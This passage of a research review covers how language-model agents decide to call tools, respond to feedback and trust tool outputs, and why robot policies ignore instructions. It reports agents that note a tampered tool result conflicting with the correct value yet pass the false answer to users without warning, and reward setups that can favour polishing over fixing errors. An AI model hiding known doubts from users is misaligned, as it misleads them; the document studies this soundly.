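These models may fail to call the tool because nothing inside them marks a question as too hard for them, or because something does but has no effect on whether they call it. Cheng and colleagues used linear probes to distinguish between these explanations.

A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, which it revises in every layer. The list at a given layer is called a hidden state. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that tries to read a fact from the hidden state:

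1. Run the model on many questions and save its hidden state at one position, such as the last word of the question in the final layer.
2. Label each question "needed" or "not needed", using the ten attempts without tools.
3. Find a weight for each number in the list, so that the weighted sum is high for "needed" questions and low for the others.
4. Check the result on questions that played no part in choosing the weights.

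The probe's reading is

p(needed) = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the hidden state, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A reading above 0.5 counts as "needed".

The researchers trained a second probe the same way, this time labelling each question by whether the model went on to call the tool. They trained both probes at every layer and at each of the last 20 positions of the question, and scored them with a correlation coefficient that is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for a useless one. The probe for calls scored above 0.4 at almost every layer and position. The probe for need passed 0.4 across large regions of layers and positions on arithmetic, but only in small ones on TruthfulQA. This makes sense, because a long sum looks hard, while the wording of a factual question gives little sign of whether the model has the answer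 wrong.

The weights of a probe also define a direction, since moving the hidden state that way raises the reading. The angle between the two probes' directions shows how closely "needed" and "will call" are related in the model's hidden states:

cos θ = (w₁ · w₂) / (|w₁| |w₂|).

The cosine is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. In some middle layers of the Qwen models, the two directions partly aligned on arithmetic. They were nearly at right angles in the late layers at the last word of the question, where the model determines how its reply begins. Pushing the hidden state towards "needed" there would barely change the reading for "will call". The cosines were also close to 0 in the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, at −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on TruthfulQA.

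The near-orthogonality of the two probes' directions is weaker evidence of a broken link than it sounds, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly orthogonal. The table of calls had already shown that need and calling are only loosely related in these models, so similar weights in the two probes would have been surprising. The loss of agreement between the middle and late layers is more informative.

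### Between recognising a need and acting on it

Cheng and colleagues then traced each question through two steps, recognition and action, in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They treated the need probe's reading at the last word and final layer as the model's recognition of whether it needed a tool. They attributed an error to recognition when the reading was wrong and the model acted in line with it, and to the transition from recognition to action when the reading was right but the model acted against it.

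Errors of the second type were by far the most common for both models on both sets of questions. Many occurred when the reading was close to 0 or 1, so they weren't just borderline cases. The researchers call this a "knowing-doing gap".

This would put the loss near the end of the five steps from help to action. But the result depends heavily on assuming that the probe measures what the model recognizes. The researchers trained the probe to match actual need, so it is right about most questions, and any wrong decision about calling the tool on those questions counts as a failure to act. With a less accurate probe, more of the same errors would have counted as failures of recognition, even though the model was unchanged.

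A successful probe shows that a hidden state contains information in an easily extracted form. It doesn't show that the model uses this information, as *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out. Testing that requires changing the hidden state and seeing whether behaviour changes too. Cheng and colleagues ran this test for the call direction, and pushing the hidden state along it produced a call in 66–100% of the cases where the model had missed a needed one. They ran no such test for the need direction, so its link to behaviour remains a correlation.

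Okcu and colleagues tested such a link in gpt-oss-20b as it moved through a small grid to reach a goal. They could decode facts about the grid from the model's hidden states, but the edits they tried on those states gave them little control over its moves. Giving the model written reasoning from a different decision redirected its moves much more strongly.

Asking the models directly leads to almost the opposite diagnosis. When Cheng and colleagues had them answer yes or no to whether a tool was necessary, the answers were poor. On arithmetic, they correlated with actual need at only 0.07–0.23, and Llama-3.1-8B answered no to every TruthfulQA question. But the models mostly acted on their answers, going against them in only 2–20% of the arithmetic problems. So the models recognise the need and fail to act if their belief is what the probe reads, but misjudge the need and act accordingly if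 their belief is what they state. The experiment can't settle which of these counts as belief.

Some evidence of the gap doesn't rely on probes. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested commercial models on news that had probably appeared after their training. Mistral Small searched the web for 39 of 191 questions and answered 38 of those correctly. It didn't search for the other 152, and on 90 of those it chose the option "not enough information", though a search would probably have supplied the information. Its prompt limited searches to current information or obscure facts it didn't know. That arguably covers these questions, but the restriction may have discouraged searching.

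The same gap can lead to too many calls. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents a source that kept returning useless results. Where the researchers recorded their judgments, the agents rated the results useless 97–100% of the time, but most of them rarely stopped querying for that reason. Agents stopped in response to the evidence only when the scaffold made them answer after five useless results in a row.

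Formatting may explain part of the gap. The scaffold runs a tool call only if it follows an exact format. *ASA* (2026) notes that even a strong internal signal that a tool is needed may therefore not produce a valid call.

### Using the probe to correct the calls

Cheng and colleagues also used the need probe to decide whether the model called a tool. If the probe's output was "needed", they forced the model to begin a tool call, and otherwise they blocked one. The first two columns of figures below show mismatch rates on questions that weren't used to train the probe. The last column, calculated from the counts in the first table, shows what the mismatch rate would be if the model had never called a tool.

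| Model and questions | Model decides | Probe decides | No calls at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6% | 9.4% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 30.5% | 19.9% | 26.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | 14.8% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 28.7% | 15.9% | 27.9% |

The most impressive reduction, for Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, came largely from stopping unneeded calls, and removing the calculator would have achieved most of it. The Llama result on arithmetic is better evidence for the probe, because there the probe had to identify the problems that needed a call. However, these rates measure how often calls matched need and don't show how many more answers were correct.

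*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy with a benchmark called When2Tool, which has 18 simulated environments and tasks at three levels of difficulty. A task might ask for the capital of France, or for a fact about an invented place that only the tool could supply. In six models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, the paper's probes were given one task that needed a tool call and one that didn't, and rated the first higher 89–96% of the time.

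The fix uses the probe's reading to choose the first sentence of the model's reply. If the probe indicates that a tool is needed, the reply opens with "I need to use a tool for this question". Otherwise, it opens with a sentence saying that no tool is necessary. The model writes the rest and can still act against the opening sentence. Across the six models, this cut tool calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. Telling the models that tools were expensive cut calls by about as much but lowered accuracy by 8.4 points, with the largest losses on the hard tasks where they needed tools most.

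Asking the models to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting worked badly for the Llama models. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% because it wrote that it would call a tool but never produced a valid call. The steering sentence also worked only partly on the Llama models, and the researchers had to force the format of the reply to get full control. The method also requires labelled tasks for each model and access to its hidden states, which users of a commercial model usually don't have.

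Most of the gain in When2Tool comes from removing calls, so it provides little evidence about adding calls that a model needs but doesn't make. Wu and colleagues did test this, using a similar probe to decide when gpt-oss-120b should search the web for a description of a person or thing. The share of questions with a search rose from 30% to 72%, and the factual accuracy score rose from 0.72 to 0.76. For Mistral Small 3.1, which never searched on its own, the score rose from 0.70 to 0.79.

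On the word problems with large numbers, however, the probe raised Mistral's calculator use from 5% to 43%, but Mistral's accuracy fell from 51% to 43%. The probe had estimated whether Mistral needed the calculator, and many of the calls evidently didn't help. Wu and colleagues also tried to use hidden states to predict whether a call would help, with much less success. Whether a call helps depends partly on what the tool returns and how well the model uses it, and neither is known when the model decides whether to call.

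### Overuse and what rewards teach

Earlier research often treated unneeded calls as the main problem. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *SMART*, defined the rate of tool overuse as

O = α · β,

where α is the share of questions a model can answer without tools and β is the share of those for which it calls one anyway. A model that can answer 80% of questions alone and calls a tool on half of those has an overuse rate of 40%. Llama-3.1-8B's rate on grade-school maths was above 50%. The formula has no term for missed calls, so a model that never used a tool would get a perfect score.

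The remedy was to fine-tune models on worked examples that included a reason, at each step, for relying on memory or using a tool. The tools included asking the user. This reduced tool use by 24% and improved performance by more than 37%, but it required further training of each model and a specially built dataset, with GPT-4o generating most of the reasoning.

Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, blame overuse partly on reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward R, a tool call adds a cost ΔC, and λ is the weight that training gives to cost. Then a call is worth making if

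P(correct with tool) − P(correct without tool) > (λ / R) · ΔC.

If the reward doesn't penalize tool calls, λ is zero, and even a tiny improvement in the chance of success justifies a call. When Zeng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model this way, it went from 2.2 to 6.8 rounds of tool calls per competition problem. At least some of the extra calls were useful. The trained model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard school mathematics competition, was 40%, compared with 10% for the model they started from.

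They then deducted 0.05 from the reward of a correct answer for each call. Across three maths tests, the average number of rounds of calls fell from 5.1 to 1.7 and accuracy fell by about one point, though on the 2024 AIME it fell by four. A 32-billion-parameter model cut its calls by 61% with no loss of average accuracy. The penalty is mild enough that one call still increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of a correct answer from 50% to 52%, so it mainly discourages calls that barely help.

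A separate experiment trained models to prefer correct solutions with few tool calls over correct solutions with many. One was ReTool-32B, an existing model already trained to use tools. The new training cut its tool calls by 83% and raised its accuracy by three points.

Rewarding only outcomes doesn't always increase tool use, however. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), a model that could zoom in on parts of an image used this tool in about 20% of its early attempts and in about 2% by the end of training, while its accuracy rose. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model also increasingly answered without tools, under the same training method Zeng and colleagues used. This is consistent with their inequality, since the reward favours answering directly if calls don't improve a model's chances during training, perhaps because it handles the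 tool badly. Outcome rewards can therefore produce either overuse or underuse, depending on whether calling tools or answering directly succeeds more often in the training tasks.

### Larger models and working agents

Cheng and colleagues ran their main experiments on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which answered single questions with one simple tool available. They repeated only the probing on Llama-3.1-70B. Evidence on leading commercial models comes mostly from their behaviour and shows that they miss fewer calls, but still a substantial number.

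Soni wrote 750 questions, on subjects such as finance and medicine, that a model could answer correctly only by calling a tool. Grok 4.3 skipped the call on 11.8% of them, GPT-5.4 Mini on 14.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 15.6%. The worst of the 19 models tested, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, skipped it on 28.5%.

In Pathirage and Srijomkwan's test, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the news questions and only 1% of the textbook ones. The models were partly responding to wording, as more than half of the news questions contained a cue such as a year or the word "recent". The test used a score that rewards searching and answering correctly and penalises not searching. On questions without a cue, that score fell from about 0.84 to 0.57.

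In Wu and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 made roughly the right number of searches, but for the wrong questions. It scored 0.85 both with no searches and when it chose to search on 32% of questions. Choosing in hindsight whether searching or not searching worked better for each question would have scored 0.94, with searches on 39%. Some of that gap is luck, because the model's answers vary between runs and a choice made in hindsight always takes the better one.

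Zeng and colleagues looked at maths problems that each model usually got wrong without tools. Gemini 3 ran code nearly once per problem, and its accuracy rose from 12% to 63%. GPT-5.2 ran code about once every five problems, and its accuracy rose from 11% to 17%. The two models had different sets of hard problems, so their results aren't directly comparable, but GPT-5.2 mostly left the tool unused on problems it usually got wrong without it.

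The result closest to a working agent comes from *The World Won't Stay Still* (2026), which classified the failures of an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. In two of three conditions, about 55–65% of failures occurred when the agent understood what had to happen and knew of the right tool but didn't call it. These figures rest on judgments about what the agent understood, but they suggest that the gap Cheng and colleagues describe isn't limited to small models.

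Adding tools can even make a model use less of its own knowledge. *When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on easy questions, with and without a related tool that couldn't answer them. With the tool, the share of correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's score fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, though it called the tool in only 7.8% of cases. It correctly identified an anemometer without a weather tool, but when given the tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information. A one-sentence instruction about the tool's scope raised its score to 64.4%, but such instructions also made models somewhat less likely to call the tool when they needed it.

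## Correct feedback that is resisted and false tool results that are accepted

An agent has to find a planted file and decide to call a tool, but feedback arrives right after its answer and is plainly about it, so the agent is unlikely to miss it. Two kinds of experiment test whether the agent then gives the feedback weight and acts on it, and their results seem to conflict. Models given correct feedback often keep their wrong answers, while agents given false results by their tools often pass those results on, even when they would have been right on their own.

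### Ten rounds of feedback

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, tested how much of a nearly perfect critique a model can use. Their test is a loop:

1. A model, called the solver, answers a question.
2. If the answer is wrong, a second model writes feedback. It sees the correct answer, all earlier attempts and, where the dataset has one, a worked solution.
3. A filter replaces the correct final answer with "[masked]" wherever it appears in the feedback.
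4. The solver gets the question again, together with all its earlier answers and the feedback on each, and makes another attempt.

The loop stops when the solver answers correctly or after ten rounds. The solver retries only the questions it got wrong, so accuracy can't fall from one round to the next.

The researchers compared three grades of feedback. The lowest was only a notice that the solver's answer was wrong. For the middle grade, the solver's own model wrote a critique after seeing the correct answer. For the highest, GPT-4.1 mini wrote it. The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, run with and without extended thinking, all from late 2024 or early 2025. They answered nine sets of questions, including the 2024 AIME and GPQA, which has hard science questions with four options each.

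Llama 4 Maverick finished at 73.3% on AIME with GPT-4.1 mini's critiques, about 27 points higher than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. On GPQA it reached 96.5%, a gain of about 11 points. So the solvers did use the critiques, but most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds, and then accuracy leveled off. After ten rounds, even the best solvers were 15–25% below their target accuracy on AIME and 3–8% below it on GPQA.

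The target is the accuracy of an ideal model that uses all the feedback it gets. Jiang and colleagues give no formula for it, but they tie it to a sorting of the remaining errors by cause, which suggests

T = A + R · (1 − A),

where A is the accuracy after the last round and R is the share of remaining errors that come from resisting good feedback. A solver that ends at 80%, with 65% of its errors put down to resistance, would have a target of 93%. If all its errors were resistance, the target would be 100%. On this reading, the shortfall is just the resisted errors counted as a share of all questions. The shortfall and the share of resisted errors are then one judgment expressed in two ways, and everything depends on how well the researchers can recognise resistance.

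### What the label "resistance" covers

OpenAI's o4-mini classified the causes of failure on the questions that the two versions of Claude never got right. It attributed between 62.8% and 100% of these failures to resistance to feedback, depending on the question set. The share was 100% on AIME for both versions and lowest on MMLU Pro, a broad set of exam questions, where o4-mini attributed 28–31% of failures to problems with the feedback itself.

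These percentages describe only the cases left after ten rounds, sometimes very few, and not the rate at which models ignore feedback. For Claude with extended thinking on GPQA, o4-mini's split was 85.7% to 14.3%, which matches a split of six to one among seven cases. AIME has 30 problems, so a shortfall of 15–25% is about five to seven problems.

Human annotators agreed with 96% of the o4-mini verdicts they checked. However, o4-mini saw only the first five rounds of each run, and a transcript shows that a solver didn't follow a hint more clearly than it shows why. A solver that understands a hint on an olympiad-style problem but can't carry it out may look just like one that disregards it. o4-mini could have answered that a problem was too complicated for the model, but it apparently never did on AIME. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) describes another way to fail without ignoring feedback, in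 which the model corrects the step the feedback concerns and then makes new mistakes later.

*Feedback Friction* reports its worst result on multiplying five-digit numbers in base 16. No solver got above 20%, even though the feedback could show every partial product and mask only the final addition. The solvers probably couldn't add reliably in base 16, so they would have failed even if they had accepted the feedback.

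Multiple-choice questions are much better evidence of real resistance. A solver with four options and ten attempts can find the right answer without understanding the critique or the subject, by avoiding options it has already tried. Jiang and colleagues found that models instead often stayed with one or two options for round after round. If a solver still hasn't solved a GPQA question after ten answers, at least seven of them must repeat an option it already knew had been marked wrong, unless some of its replies named no option.

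In some of these repeats, though, the model may have considered the feedback and rejected it. Llama 4 Scout was asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution. It chose wheat and cited Norman Borlaug's high-yielding varieties. The feedback told it to work out which crop came first but offered no fact that counted against wheat, and the model chose wheat again. Jiang and colleagues present this as resistance, but the model may have kept its answer because it had a reason for wheat and was given none against it.

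### The search for a cause

Jiang and colleagues tested several explanations. One was that models resist when they are confident. They measured confidence as the average probability the model gave to each piece of text in its first answer:

confidence = exp[(1/T) · Σ log p(aₜ)],

where T is here the number of pieces and p(aₜ) is the probability of the piece at position t, given everything before it. On GPQA and several other sets, high confidence meant that the first answer was more likely to be right. It did not reliably predict how much a model improved with feedback.

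The first version of the paper therefore ruled confidence out, but the version of *Feedback Friction* published at the NeurIPS conference reverses this. It measures confidence by semantic entropy and finds that high-confidence answers do resist correction. To calculate semantic entropy, researchers sample several answers to one question, group those that mean the same thing, and compute

H = −Σ p(c) · log p(c),

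where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. If every sample gives the same answer, H is 0. If the samples split evenly between two answers, H is about 0.69. The new measure is probably the better one for this purpose. A model can be unsure how to word its reasoning and still reach the same conclusion every time, which would lower the average probability and leave the entropy at zero.

The researchers found no support for the other explanations, but not all of their tests were strong. Familiarity, measured by how often people view the relevant Wikipedia pages, had no consistent relation to accuracy. To test complexity, the researchers compared five-digit with six-digit multiplication, and Llama 4 Scout improved more on the harder task. However, it began at 2.2% on one and 0.9% on the other, so it could hardly do either task. Of the 29 GPQA questions that at least one of the three Llama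 models failed, all three failed only two. Faulty questions are therefore unlikely to be a main cause, though each model may still lack different skills.

Raising the temperature from round to round barely helped. Accuracy improved more when the solver also produced 25 answers in each round and the scaffold discarded any it had given in earlier rounds, then picked at random from the rest. This helped on both multiple-choice and open questions, but accuracy still fell short of the target. The scaffold was enforcing the simplest lesson of the feedback, which is not to give the same answer again. Part of the gain came from correcting the models' failure to apply this lesson themselves, and part came from making more distinct guesses.

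Models can correct a wrong answer on another attempt even when the feedback adds nothing. *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026) looked at wrong answers that models corrected over repeated attempts, and attributed 47.7% of the corrections to the feedback. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) had models play students with a particular misconception. Feedback aimed at that misconception changed their answers barely more than feedback aimed at a different one, because the models dropped the role and solved the problem from scratch either way. A changed answer is therefore weak evidence that a model took in the content of the feedback.

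### Newer models and ordinary complaints

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, control for the effect of a second attempt by comparing revisions made with feedback to revisions made without it. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 demanding questions, mostly about code and mathematics, and had another model write four versions of each answer, each with one small error. One error removed the condition from a database command, so that it deleted all users instead of only the inactive ones. A model then revised the flawed answers, given either no comment or a short, casual complaint that included the fix.

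The larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, repaired 86.3% of the errors without feedback and 95.6% with it. For the much smaller Qwen3-8B, the rate rose from 49.2% to 80.8% according to the paper's tables, and from 42.7% to 77.9% according to its text. With either set of figures, feedback removed roughly two-thirds of each model's failures. Qwen3-8B still failed about one time in five after a user had told it what to change.

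The researchers also used 1,000 complaints from real conversations, most of which are probably less clear than the invented ones. Gemini addressed the complaint in 70% of cases when it couldn't see the complaint and in 89% when it could. Qwen's rate rose from 26% to 53%. These figures are less reliable because the AI judge that decided whether a revision addressed the complaint agreed poorly with human annotators on real conversations. Their agreement was 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors.

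Results are similar when the feedback comes from machines. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) gave four models error messages and failed tests from their attempts at 32 programming problems that models often got wrong. All four improved. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, made steady gains, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 mini made smaller ones.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found a way training could discourage models from using feedback. They selected the planted errors that Gemini 3 Flash had repaired only with the user's help, and asked a stronger Gemini model whether the revision made with that help was better than the one made without it. The stronger model chose the repaired answer only 54.6% of the time, and only 34% of the time for real complaints. It tended to favour revisions that improved the style and left the error in place.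 If a developer used such a judge to assign rewards, a model would often get a higher reward for polishing its answer than for correcting it. The researchers expect the problem to carry over to training, but they didn't train a model to test this.

### False results from tools

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested the reverse case. They gave agents running on 14 models one of three tools and tampered with what it returned:

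- **Web search.** The agents answered 418 factual questions. A model rewrote the search results to support a plausible wrong answer, for example that Olaf Scholz was still the German chancellor.
- **Sub-agent.** The agents summarised papers and novels from another agent's reports. One main claim in each report was false, such as that the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, relies on convolution and not attention.
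- **Code executor.** The agents solved 300 arithmetic problems. Every number in the program's output was wrong by up to a factor of two, and half had the wrong sign as well.

The adoption rate is the share of runs in which the false content ended up in the agent's final answer, counting only runs in which the agent received that content. The override rate is the same share for questions that the model had answered correctly without a tool in at least two of three attempts.

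| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

With the code executor, the rate at which models adopted false answers ranged from 4.9% for Muse Glimmer to 60.4% for GPT-5.4 nano, which solved 93.6% of the problems correctly by itself. Larger models generally adopted false answers less often, but in a smaller search test with 90 questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 still adopted the false answer in 49–59% of the runs in which they received it.

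Much of this trust is reasonable. When the search results were correct, six of the models answered 94.2% of the questions correctly, compared with about 53% without search. Many of the questions were about recent events, where a model should trust a search over its memory. The tampering also changed every result relevant to the answer and removed the correct answer even from web addresses, so the agent saw no source that contradicted the false answer.

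Errors on facts that never change are harder to excuse. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several answered Albert II after reading the false results. The override rate on questions about such facts was still 54%.

However, the agents were less likely to accept false results that were clearly implausible. When the search results gave an absurd answer, such as "11" for the name of the chancellor, adoption fell to 12.6%. In the arithmetic test, agents adopted 56.3% of the false numbers that had the right sign but only 14.7% of those with the wrong sign. They evidently compare results with what they expect, but too loosely to catch most plausible errors.

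### Doubts that never reach the user

Agents often had the right answer but gave the wrong one. The best evidence comes from two Qwen models, because their full reasoning can be read. When they adopted a false number in arithmetic runs, they mentioned some conflict with the tool's output 88–96% of the time, and the correct value appeared in their reasoning 64–73% of the time. They warned the user in 12 of 528 of these runs. A "conflict" could be as minor as a remark about rounding, but a model that writes down the correct number and then reports a different one has clearly noticed the problem.

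For the other models tested, only summaries of the reasoning were available, and some runs had no summaries. GPT-5.4 mini's summaries mentioned a conflict in 4.1% of cases. Across all models, with search and the code executor, 4.2% of the final answers that contained false content included a warning to the user. Half of Muse Glimmer's such answers with search included one, and excluding that model lowers the overall figure to 1.5%.

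The setup may have pushed agents towards the tool's answer. The prompt for the arithmetic task included the instruction "use the tool to solve the problem", so agents that reported the tool's number may partly have been doing as they were told. Agents also tended to make more calls when the output was false, apparently to check it. But the experimenters distorted all results for a given problem by the same factor, so an agent that ran its program again got the same wrong number and had more reason to believe it.

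Yang and colleagues tried several instructions against overreliance. The best overall told the agent to run a different kind of check whenever a result conflicted with what it knew. Averaged over six models, this reduced adoption of tampered results from 75.4% to 70.0% for search, from 39.0% to 35.2% for the sub-agent and from 40.2% to 30.4% for the code executor. The modest effect on search is unsurprising because a second search also returned tampered results. When the results were correct, the instruction barely reduced accuracy. Telling agents to compare each result with their own knowledge worked better for search and the sub-agent, but it also made them doubt correct results, and accuracy fell by three to four points.

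Training did little to help. Fine-tuning on successful runs with correct search results raised adoption by 12 points in gpt-oss-20b and lowered it by 6 in Gemma 4 31B, and both models became less accurate when the results were correct. If transcripts with reliable tools teach blind trust, adoption should rise, as it did in gpt-oss-20b but not in Gemma. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers after both true and false results changed adoption by less than three points in every model. These training runs used only a few hundred examples or questions, so larger ones might do better.

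The models' hidden states contained more information than their answers did. Linear probes could distinguish true from false numbers almost perfectly among those the agent went on to accept. Pushing the hidden state along a similar direction lowered adoption in Qwen3-30B from 58% to 45%, but accuracy rose only from 23% to 29%. In the other two models, accuracy improved little or not at all. This resembles the gap between need and action that Cheng and colleagues found for tool calls, and the same caution about probes applies.

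### Requested, ready-made or easy to use

Trained agents do accept some outside information. Some models keep a wrong answer through ten rounds of critique, while others of the same broad kind drop a right answer because of one search result. Whether an agent accepts information must therefore depend on something about the information or how it reaches the agent.

The difference may depend on whether the agent requested the information. An agent calls a tool because its plan needs the result, while a critique interrupts a plan that seemed finished. This would fit Engländer and colleagues' hypothesis that agents learn to fetch what their plan calls for and overlook the rest. Yang and colleagues' data allow a partial test, because the researchers also gave six models the same kinds of false content presented as supplied by the user or under the heading "Context".

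| Content | Returned by a tool the agent called | Supplied by the user | Under a "Context" heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | 75.4% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| Sub-agent's reports | 39.0% | 36.7% | 37.4% |
| Output of a calculation | 40.2% | 1.8% | 3.8% |

Agents adopted search results and reports about as often when the user volunteered them as when the agent had requested them. The calculations are a poor test of whether requesting matters, even though they appear to show a large effect. In the tool condition, the prompt ordered the agent to use the tool. In the other conditions the agent had no tool, and a model that does the sum itself will usually notice that the number it was given is wrong. Requesting may still matter when the agent would otherwise overlook the information, as with a file in a folder. But once the agent has the information in front of it, having requested it doesn't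 seem to be what makes the agent believe it. Answers to questions an agent asks its user are a separate case, which a later section covers.

The difference is more likely to come from the form of the information. A false search result contains an answer that the agent can copy, whereas the critiques in *Feedback Friction* had the answer masked, so the solver had to work it out. Don-Yehiya and colleagues varied the form while keeping the source the same. The table shows how often the models repaired the planted errors.

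| The user's comment | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Says only that the answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Says what the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| Says how to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Stating the fix helped both models about three times as much as saying only that something was wrong. When the planted error swapped a cause and its effect, the vaguer feedback lowered Gemini's repair rate from 84.8% to 79.6%.

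A stated fix is also easier to use, so the table can't separate the effect of form from the effect of difficulty. Difficulty probably matters, since gpt-oss-120b used complete planted solutions about half as often when it had to decrypt them first. But it can't be the whole explanation, because solvers kept choosing option B after being told it was wrong, and that information is easy to use. None of these experiments measured the weight of advice, which a later section explains, so they show whether an answer changed but not how far a model moved towards the correction.

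The repeated options suggest that it also matters whether the model has already committed to an answer. In *Feedback Friction*, the solver had given an answer, and each retry put all its earlier wrong answers back into its context. An agent reading a search result usually hasn't answered yet, even if it knows the answer. *In-Place Feedback* reports that accumulated dialogue history contributes to failed corrections, and its remedy is for the user to edit the faulty step directly, so that the model continues from corrected text. The high repair rates in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' study also fit this explanation, because another model had written the flawed answers and the prompt asked for a revision. But those errors were also small and the answers otherwise sound, which would make the errors easier to repair whoever had written them.

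## Robots that ignore their instructions

Most of the help discussed so far was optional, whereas a robot's instruction is guidance from an overseer and often the only statement of what the robot should do. Yet some robots perform about the same when researchers leave the instruction blank, and they continue with the old task when researchers change the instruction.

These robots run on vision-language-action models. Developers take a model that already handles images and text and fine-tune it on recorded demonstrations of a robot arm, each with a written instruction such as "pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket". At each decision, the model receives the current camera images and the instruction, then outputs the arm's next few movements. Because the model receives the instruction every time, any loss of that information happens in later processing. Most of these models output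 only movements, so they can't signal a refusal to an overseer.

### What happens when the instruction is blank

Much of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a simulated test with four suites of ten tasks each. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied its scenes and instructions in seven ways and tested ten models. Rewording the instruction lowered the success rate by 25.3 points on average, less than any other change except a new background.

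When the researchers blanked the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the suite where the robot picks up a named object, which suggests that it was ignoring instructions rather than understanding paraphrases of them. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to carry out the original task. Fei and colleagues conclude that models tend to "ignore language instructions completely". That is too strong for the group as a whole, since rewording lowered the scores of the original OpenVLA by 50 points and of π0, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, by 33.

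Whether a robot needs its instruction depends heavily on the scene. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) removed the instruction from three already trained models. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model without instructions and compared it with one trained normally. The table shows success rates in percent, with instructions and then without.

| Suite | Tasks per scene | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0.5 | Lian and colleagues' model |
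|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | One | 98.4 → 98.2 | 98.8 → 26.8 | 98.2 → 56.6 | 98.8 → 99.6 |
| Spatial | One | 97.6 → 83.2 | 96.8 → 28.0 | 98.8 → 68.2 | 97.8 → 90.2 |
| Long | Mostly one | 94.5 → 85.0 | 85.2 → 15.6 | 92.4 → 71.6 | 92.0 → 86.0 |
| Goal | Ten | 97.9 → 10.0 | 95.8 → 3.4 | 98.0 → 10.2 | 97.4 → 9.8 |

In the Goal suite, ten tasks share one kitchen scene. Without instructions, three of the four models scored about 10%, which is what a robot would score if it always did the same one of the ten tasks.

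The drops for π0 and π0.5 in the other suites don't prove that these models used the meaning of the words, because a blank instruction is also an input they never saw in training. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that replacing the object names with random nouns barely affected π0.5 on the Object suite (98.2% to 96.6%), while replacing the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence cut its success to 64.9%. A model can also be sensitive to wording and still follow instructions. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues, 2026) found that adding two irrelevant words lowered one small model's success by 76 points, although that model did switch tasks when given another task's instruction.

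### Why training can leave the instruction unread

Several of these papers explain the neglect with conditional mutual information. Call the image V, the instruction L and the action A. The information that the instruction adds about the action, once the image is known, is

I(A; L | V) = H(A | V) − H(A | V, L),

where H measures the remaining uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

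If a scene contains a soup tin and a bottle of sauce, and every demonstration in that scene shows the robot picking up the soup, the image alone determines the action, which here is the choice of object. The entropy of the action given the image, H(A | V), is 0. The instruction can't reduce it further, so it adds 0 bits.

Now suppose that half the demonstrations in the same scene ask for the soup and half for the sauce. From the image alone, the action is a coin toss:

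H(A | V) = −½ log₂ ½ − ½ log₂ ½ = 1 bit.

The instruction determines the action, so H(A | V, L) is 0 and the instruction adds 1 bit. With ten equally common tasks, it would add log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. With two tasks, it adds much less if one is rare. If 19 in 20 demonstrations are of picking up the soup, the instruction adds only 0.29 bits on average.

*LangForce* also gives an upper limit:

I(A; L | V) ≤ H(L | V).

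An instruction can add information only to the extent that it can't be predicted from the scene. If a scene always comes with the same instruction, the instruction adds no information.

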